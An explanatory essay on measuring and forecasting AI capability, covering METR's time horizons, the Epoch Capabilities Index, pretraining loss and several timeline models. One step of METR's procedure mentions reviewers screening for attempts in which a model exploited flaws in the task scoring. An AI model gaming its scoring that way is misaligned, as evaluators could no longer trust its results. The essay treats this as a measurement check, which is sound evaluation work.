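A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored from 0 to 100%. It saturates when the best models get nearly everything right, so a better model can hardly score higher. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI.

Scores can mislead even before that point. If, for example, ability grows by the same amount every year and the score follows a logistic curve, the yearly scores might be 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. A straight line through 27%, 50% and 73% would predict 96% the next year and an impossible 119% the year after. The last three scores alone would make progress seem to be slowing, although ability is still growing at the same pace.

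Switching to a harder benchmark interrupts the record of AI capability, because a score of 30% on the new test can't be compared directly with 90% on the old one. To get a long record, a forecaster has to put easy and hard tests on a common scale.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's scale is the time a skilled person needs for a task. The procedure, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, goes like this:

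1. Collect self-contained tasks that a computer can score automatically. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.
2. Pay professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Where there are no reliable times, use an expert's estimate or the time a tester took.
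3. Give an AI model the tools it needs and let it attempt each task six times. Reviewers look for attempts in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring.
4. Fit a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. Read off the lengths at which the curve passes 50% and 80%. These are the model's time horizons.
6. Plot the horizons of successive record-setting models against their release dates, with a logarithmic vertical axis, and fit a straight line. Its slope gives the doubling time.

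If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, it can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the length of the task, h the 50% horizon and b the steepness. Suppose, as an illustration, that h is four hours and b is 1. The model then succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour. A steeper curve would bring the two horizons closer together.

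METR reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a model with a four-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every four-hour task. GPT-5 was tested on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its estimated horizon at the time. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

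The parts of a long task also have to depend on each other. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated system is closer to what METR means by a long task, because each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

### The 2025 trend and its revision

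In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. In January 2026 METR published a revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228 tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
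| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which she wrote after joining METR. The other rows are METR's figures from January, before it corrected its curve fitting in March.

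The new tasks left the doubling time over the whole record at 196 days but shortened the recent doubling times:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower estimates for earlier models and higher ones for later models make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the measured pace depends partly on which tasks are in the suite. The 196-day figure for the revised tasks also relies partly on old estimates, because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

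The starting year affects the growth rate far more than the revision does. Over two years, the horizon grows 13-fold at the slowest of these rates and about 300-fold at the fastest. *METR Time Horizons* recounts that METR's original report mentioned a possible speed-up from 2024, based on only six data points. Results from later models support that speed-up.

A forecaster still has to decide whether the speed-up will last. The long-run trend averages over several changes in how developers build AI and includes slow periods that may never return. The trend since 2024 reflects current methods, but it covers so little time that one temporary boost could account for much of its slope.

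### When models outgrow the tasks

The fitted curve is reliable only if the model fails a fair number of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

The new suite was meant to prevent this, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes it too as "nearly saturated" in the months after its release. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

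METR responded in November by using much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also introduced a separate capability index, the MCI. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. That is slower than the 89-day rate but much faster than the original trend's seven months.

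The models did worse on the tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR is also trying measures that do not need ever longer tasks. In its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers worked for eight hours on speeding up a program that trains a model, some using Claude Opus 4.6 and others the later Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This kind of experiment compares how much two models help people, so it still works when neither model could do the whole job alone. But it covers only one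 kind of task, and nobody can run it on the models of 2019 to build a long record.

### Errors in the human times

METR's January suite included 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. It estimated the lengths of the other 26, so the time horizons of the best models depend heavily on those estimates.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. METR had ignored failed human attempts, and accounting for them raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

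An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, because it moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so with a doubling time of 131 days, it shifts an extrapolated date by about five months.

An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, for example, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional. METR would then underestimate both the horizons of recent models and how fast horizons are growing. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

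Human time may also measure difficulty for AI unevenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* drops the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, while longer tasks get harder at a fairly steady rate. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

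This could explain part of the rapid growth since 2023, because GPT-4 started at the bottom of the flat stretch, but it can't explain the growth during 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was already past 30 minutes in February 2025, and the record rose from one hour to 5.3 hours by November, a doubling time of just under four months.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

Most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and results that no program can score. METR designed its tasks to avoid all of this, and critics argue that its headline trend therefore exaggerates what AI can do. METR also rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make them resemble real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been the main result.

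Automatic scoring adds to the problem. A study in METR's *Notes* looked at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix faults in real software projects, and found that the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

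METR accepts much of this. It says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, and that its task times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project, who might do a "two-hour" task much faster.

METR defends the trend in its time horizons rather than their level. When it estimated horizons in other domains, it found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a kind of work has a horizon a hundred times shorter but the same 131-day doubling time, it is 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years and five months.

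That defence is reasonable but limited, because METR could only measure domains that have scored tasks. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the result. Progress may be slower where success is hard to define, such as in choosing a research direction. The poor results on METR's judgement tasks are a reason to take this possibility seriously, though a single round of tests can't show a trend.

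### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI avoids human times altogether. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, using a statistical model set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The model gives each AI system a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and relates them to scores by a logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* is the benchmark's steepness. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce all the known scores together.

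Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 120 and a hard one 150, and *a* is 0.1 for both.

| Capability | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 73% | 12% |
| 150 | 95% | 50% |
| 170 | 99% | 88% |

The two best systems score almost the same on the easy benchmark but differ on the hard one. If the weakest system had taken only the easy benchmark and the strongest only the hard one, they could still be compared through the middle system, which took both. Epoch AI can therefore retire old benchmarks and add new ones without restarting the record.

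The case for one scale is that systems which do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, and 0.68 even when the two tested different kinds of ability. (A value of 1 would mean that both ranked the systems identically.)

*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the index's arbitrary scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 at its medium setting. A ten-point gain multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor anywhere on the scale, but it doesn't correspond to a fixed increase in the work an AI can do. A forecaster can therefore extend the trend easily but has little basis for saying what score an AI would need to transform the economy.

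A single number also doesn't show differences between skills. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the index in autumn 2026 with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software alone, Fable led with 167 to Astra's 164.

Epoch AI reported in its newsletter of 11 November 2026 that the record was 174, set by Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly tied it. In September, Epoch AI had estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

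### One acceleration or two?

That rate is about twice the earlier one, and the change came as developers introduced reasoning models. Epoch AI also found an acceleration around then on other measures, but not on an index built from WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused reinforcement learning on working under such limits, so the faster progress may be partly confined to the skills they train for.

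In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at each company separately. OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled once, at about the time it would have expanded its training of reasoning models. On this account, the leading edge appears to have accelerated twice only because Anthropic made the same jump later and then took the lead from OpenAI.

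METR's researchers, who had better access to the evidence, reached a different conclusion. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the speedup. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't check this conclusion.

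If a new training method caused the change, the index should follow a steeper straight line until the method stops producing gains. If instead AI is speeding up the research that improves it, the line should keep getting steeper.

### Pretraining loss

Developers have long used another measure internally. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. The pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. If the model gave the correct tokens probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

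loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Loss has no top score, although it can't fall below a floor set by the inherent unpredictability of the text. The test text must be absent from the training data, or the model may have memorised it. OpenAI tests on its own unpublished code. According to *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a conversation between OpenAI staff, they joke that a model is its "monorepo loss", meaning its loss on the company's code collection.

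On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's perplexity record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly make use of intelligence that comes from learning to predict, and he proposes perplexity as a measure that companies could share when setting safety limits. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his own company's curve, which also falls over time (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

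OpenAI's record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, and METR fitted two straight lines to it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell by 2% a year before the change and by 14% a year after it.

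A forecaster who had relied on loss in 2025 would have badly underestimated AI. GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Over that period, OpenAI's progress came mostly from work after pretraining, which loss does not capture. According to Lorica (2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*), GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly equal losses but ECI capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 ECI points a year, that gap equals about 19 months of progress.

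The link between loss and useful ability is also weak. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Losses are comparable only when the test text and the tokenizer stay the same. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published curve may not correct for this.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sharp bend in 2026 is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of test code is small. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could explain why the loss broke from its trend while the ECI and METR's own index did not (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

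The most ordinary explanation is a backlog. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company may then have used computing power it already had for several larger runs in quick succession. A backlog can clear only once, so if this explanation is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly again. If it keeps falling at the 2026 rate through the next few generations of models, the backlog cannot be the main cause.

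## Turning a capability trend into a date

To turn a capability trend into a date, forecasters have to choose the level of capability at which AI could replace programmers or transform the economy. Reasonable people disagree about that level by a factor of a thousand or more.

### From 12 hours to a working year

The following calculation is an illustration and not a forecast. It starts from Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and applies the date formula with three doubling times from METR's data. A working month is 167 hours and a working year is 2,000. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings, or 498 days if each lasts 131 days.

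| Threshold | Doublings | 89 days each | 131 days each | 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.8 | Early 2027 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| One working year | 7.4 | Late 2027 | Late 2028 | Early 2030 |
| A hundred working years | 14.0 | Mid-2029 | Early 2031 | Second half of 2033 |

The highest threshold is 1,200 times the lowest, but at 131 days per doubling, the dates for reaching them are less than four years apart. The starting figure has an error range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and going from one end to the other shifts each date by 16 months.

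The required reliability matters about as much. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore adds 3.4 doublings to the forecast, which take 14 months if the horizon doubles every 131 days and 22 months if it doubles every 196 days.

The dates in the table also depend on doubling times staying constant. If instead the next doubling takes 131 days and each one after it is 10% shorter, the horizon reaches a working year in early 2028 and a hundred working years in late 2028, and it becomes infinite in the autumn of 2029. The choice between the two higher thresholds then moves the date by less than a year.

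### How long a task is long enough?

Most of a programmer's work consists of pieces that take less than a month, which is an argument for a low threshold. But someone who has worked on a program for years knows things about it that no month-long task would test. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether automating coding would need a horizon of one month or a hundred years at 80% success. He settled on three years, then later cut that to one because of Opus 4.6's impressive performance, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

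The figure also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) forecasts a 50% horizon of years to decades at the end of 2026 on coding tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but only hours or days on the same tasks at 90% reliability. Two working years and two working days differ by eight doublings, so a threshold means little unless the forecaster also states the tasks and the success rate.

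Other measures have the same problem. The AI Futures Project found that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue is easier to interpret than an index score, but the group still had to guess how much a company would be earning when AI took over its programming.

### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI tried to derive a threshold from theory. Its Direct Approach estimates how much computation it would take to train a language model to produce scientific writing that a judge could not distinguish from a scientist's. It assumes that a model that passes this test is as good at the task as the scientist, and that automating science would transform the economy.

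The judge reads a text and tries to work out whether a person or a model wrote it. Each token provides a little evidence. For an ideal judge, who draws exactly the right conclusion from every token, the average evidence per token equals the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. A scaling law, a formula that relates loss to the size of the model and its training data, then gives the computation needed to make that excess small enough. Epoch AI used one that DeepMind had fitted to more than 400 language models:

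loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the part of the loss that no model can remove. A and B are constants.

Here is the calculation with central values from Epoch AI's ranges:

1. A judge who starts undecided and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of 9 to 1. On the scale used for loss, that is ln 9, or about 2.2 units of evidence.
2. People are worse judges than this ideal. Epoch AI's median guess was that they need 53 times as much text, a ratio it called the human slowdown factor. A model can therefore give away about 117 units before a person catches it.
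3. The model has to remain convincing for about 21,000 tokens, the middle of a range that Epoch AI based on the length of scientific papers. It can give away at most 117/21,000, or 0.0056 units per token.
4. The cheapest model with an excess loss that small takes roughly 10³⁴ FLOP to train with 2023 algorithms.

Epoch AI treated this requirement as a soft upper limit, because AI might automate research without imitating papers perfectly. It therefore moved the whole distribution two-sevenths of the way, in orders of magnitude, towards 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time. This lowers 10³⁴ to about 3 × 10³¹. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, as it did after 2020, it will go from 10²⁵ to that level in a little over six years, reaching it in about 2029.

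The full model, which treated growth in spending, hardware and algorithms as uncertain, also had a median of 2029. It gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Epoch AI presented these as the results of a simple extrapolation, not as its overall view.

The dates are extremely sensitive to how hard the judge is to convince. Under the scaling law, computation rises with about the 6.5th power of the required quality, so an AI model that has to stay convincing for ten times as long needs about three million times as much computation. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* tested this sensitivity on a version of the forecasting model with a median of 2033. Requiring ten times as much convincing text moved the median to 2057. Assuming that people need only two to five times as much text as an ideal judge (a multiple called the slowdown factor) moved it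 to 2076, because sharper judges require a better AI model. Epoch AI had no experimental data on how well people judge text and took its slowdown factor from a poll of its own staff.

The scaling law is also in doubt. In 2024 Epoch AI reconstructed DeepMind's data from a graph and found that the published formula did not fit the data. When Convergence Analysis put the corrected values into a separate version of the code, the median date moved from 2054 to 2044. Even with a correct formula, the forecast assumes that the law holds for training runs a billion times larger than any in 2023.

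Experience since then supports treating the requirement as an upper limit. OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 hardly changed the loss, so the Direct Approach does not count that progress.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project again used time horizons in the model it published in December 2025. The model's main milestone is an automated coder, the group's term for an AI that can fully automate coding. A simulation starts with METR's trend and a guess at the time horizon an automated coder would need, then uses the trend to convert that horizon into a required amount of effective compute. The date then depends on how fast effective compute grows.

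This lets the forecasters include factors that a straight line leaves out. Shortages of chips, money, energy or skilled staff could slow growth in compute and research, while AI that does part of the research could speed up that growth. Davidson's earlier model had a similar feedback loop, but based its compute requirement on the brain instead of on measured performance.

The forecasters also let horizons grow faster than exponentially. They argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, making its time horizon infinite, which exponential growth can never achieve. This is a reason to expect the trend to bend upwards at some point, but not within any particular decade. When Kokotajlo switched to a plain exponential and kept his other settings, his forecast for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. A doubling time of about four months brought it back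 to 2030.

After coding, the model tracks research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. Faster coding alone has diminishing returns, because researchers still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which could replace all of a company's human researchers.

The forecasters then adjusted the results by hand. Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo moved his median by a year, from 2029 to 2030, partly out of general caution.

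Lifland had good reason to allow for mistakes, because the group's previous model, built for its April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, had put a similar milestone in January 2027 with his median settings, and the new one put it in December 2031. About two years of the difference arose because the new model gave AI a smaller effect on research. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of research, progress stayed twice as fast forever, even though discoveries get harder to make. New parameter estimates, slower growth in compute and staff, and the need for computers to run experiments each added about a year.

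### A model with eight parameters

The METR researcher Thomas Kwa thought the AI Futures Model was too complicated, with 33 parameters, and too sensitive to assumptions about time horizons. Changing one parameter, which sets how quickly successive time-horizon doublings get easier, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents his alternative, which has eight parameters and does not use time horizons.

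Kwa's main quantity is f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the rest, so they get through research 1/(1 − f) times as fast. If AI does half the tasks, their speed doubles, and if it does 90%, they work ten times as fast. Software then improves at the rate

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

Here S is software efficiency, L is the number of researchers and C is the available compute. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β sets how quickly discoveries get harder. The share f follows a logistic curve as effective compute, C × S, grows.

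We can check the result roughly by hand. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI could do about 37% of research tasks in January 2026, and raising that to 99% requires a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. He assumed that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that pace, AI would reach 99% in 5.7 years, in the autumn of 2031. The simulations' median is 2032 because they also include slower growth in compute after 2029, harder discoveries and increasing help from AI.

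Kwa cautiously assumed that f never reaches 100% and that doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another. He concluded that under any reasonable model, superhuman AI researchers would arrive before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it. But he built his model in about 15 hours from educated guesses. It is also a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, so the agreement between the two is not independent evidence. He also couldn't test it against the past, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

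### Extrapolating the speed-up

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had also come to doubt that any particular time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) instead gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. A threshold for uplift is easier to justify because uplift directly measures how much work AI is taking over.

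The simplest version extrapolates the growth of uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means AI provides no help. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

Present uplift is hard to measure, however. In surveys, Anthropic staff's estimates of it rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. METR (2026), reviewing the company's February 2026 risk report, judged one such survey weak evidence because of its small sample, the framing of its questions, and the difficulty people have in judging their own speed-up. METR's own trial found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2. That is probably too low, as METR acknowledged, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. If uplift were 1.04, Kokotajlo's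 other settings would give a date in spring 2030.

Kokotajlo found it encouraging that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, but the agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs. The AI Futures Project noted that the forecasters might have been biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own values for it.

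### When AI speeds up AI research

In November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which provided a test of the model's treatment of automated research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold speedup on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and says METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

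Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by then. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

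They tried several ways of extending the new data:

| What they extended | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent progress in research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The extra speed-up from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
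| The AI Futures Model, using only simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve roughly two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Better algorithms come from both researchers' work and computer experiments. If the two contribute equally, researchers have to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Discoveries also get harder as they accumulate, so she puts researchers' current speed-up at about ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times.

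In Kwa's model, a tenfold speed-up means AI does 90% of research tasks. With mid-range settings and steady growth, effective compute would reach the level needed for this around the start of 2029. If Cotra is right, progress is about two years ahead of Kwa's model.

The feedback may continue, because faster research produces AI that speeds up research further. Cotra's naive extrapolation of it reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. But when METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 that September, it thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research, although it was uncertain.

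The new dates depend heavily on largely redacted evidence from one company. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, depending on the method of analysis. The estimate was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others. The five dates in the table agree fairly well, but most would move later if METR's estimate turned out to be too high.

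### Are present abilities a good guide?

Erdil accepts that trends can predict progress on tasks that AI already does with some competence. He thinks they fail for tasks it can't yet do, because forecasters then assume that future AI will be a better version of today's. In 2013 the researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to take over work that a programmer could reduce to explicit rules, but neural networks then learned tasks for which nobody could write the rules. A few years later, some economists described AI as a machine for making predictions, shortly before it began to write programs and produce images.

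Erdil's main example is an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu took an estimate that language models could affect 20% of tasks, measured by wages, and assumed that 23% of those would be worth automating, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Companies would save 30% of labour costs on these tasks, or about 15% of total costs. Cutting costs by 15% on 4.6% of tasks raises output by about 0.7%. Erdil considers this estimate reasonable for "LLMs, but better". However, it leaves out everything else that AI might learn to do in the meantime, which he expects to account for most of the gains.

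If Erdil is right, extrapolated dates for economic change tend to be too late, but the same weakness can also make them too early. AI may keep improving quickly at coding while making little progress on jobs that require physical skill or long experience of a particular workplace. A forecaster who uses a coding trend to predict when office work will be fully automated is assuming that AI will acquire the missing skills on the same schedule.

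The AI Futures Project's partial answer is to apply the trend first to coding and AI research, which are close to what METR measures. Automated researchers would then find ways to teach AI the remaining skills. This avoids forecasting each skill separately, but it makes the later dates depend on how fast automated research can solve problems that nobody has solved yet. Erdil's own estimate from the brain's resources covers tasks with no trend, but it cannot give a precise date either.

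### From test results to finished work

Benchmark scores also exaggerate how much usable work AI can do today. Even the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index fell short when Epoch tried them on its own staff's work. A study of coding agents found that companies produced more code but did not release more software, according to an Ars Technica report relayed by AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (October 2026). People still had to review the code, which used up the time saved.

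For example, if programmers spend half their time coding and half on work that AI can't speed up, and every project needs both in fixed proportion, then even instantaneous coding would let them finish only twice as many projects. Yet by the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff were adding about eight times as much code to the company's programs as before. Either AI had sped up much of the other work too, or much of the extra code was worth less. Kwa thinks the figure may reflect a large gain in research speed, though others at METR disagree. A commenter on his post described the second possibility, in which faster coding let people test more product ideas but they found good ones about as often as before.

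This objection is serious for thresholds based on test scores but weaker for thresholds based on uplift. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project points out that AI systems' unreliable judgement and lack of trustworthiness have already reduced uplift, so the measured trend should include their effect. He adds that if judgement and trustworthiness improve more slowly than technical skill, they will hold back a growing share of the work and the trend will slow. Extrapolating the uplift trend would then give a date that is too early, even if uplift were measured perfectly.

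## Why the dates differ by decades

Forecasters have put transformative AI, or something close to it, anywhere from the 2020s to after 2100. The table compares their main forecasts, using the median date where the forecaster gave one and otherwise a single predicted date.

| Forecast | Event | Threshold | Growth | Date | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware: Moravec, 1998 | A $1,000 computer matches the brain | 10¹⁴ instructions a second | Doubles every year | 2020s | – |
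| Hardware: Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level AI | 10¹⁶ operations a second | Moore's law | 2029 | – |
| Training compute: Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | Anchors with medians from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP | 3.6× a year at first | 2052 | 10% by 2031, 78% by 2100 |
| Training compute: Epoch AI, 2023 | Transformative AI | About 3 × 10³¹ FLOP | Varies between simulations | 2029 | 10% by 2025, 85% by 2050 |
| Milestones: Korotayev, 2018 | Breakthroughs become infinitely frequent | – | Each gap is half the last | 2029 | – |
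| Milestones: Modis, 2026 | The next major breakthrough | – | Gaps lengthen | About 2050 | – |
| World output: Roodman, 2020 | Output becomes infinite | – | Growth speeds up as output rises | 2047 | 16 years either side, for the median only |
| Record of failure: Davidson, 2021 | AGI | – | Research effort and compute keep growing | After 2100 | 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 |
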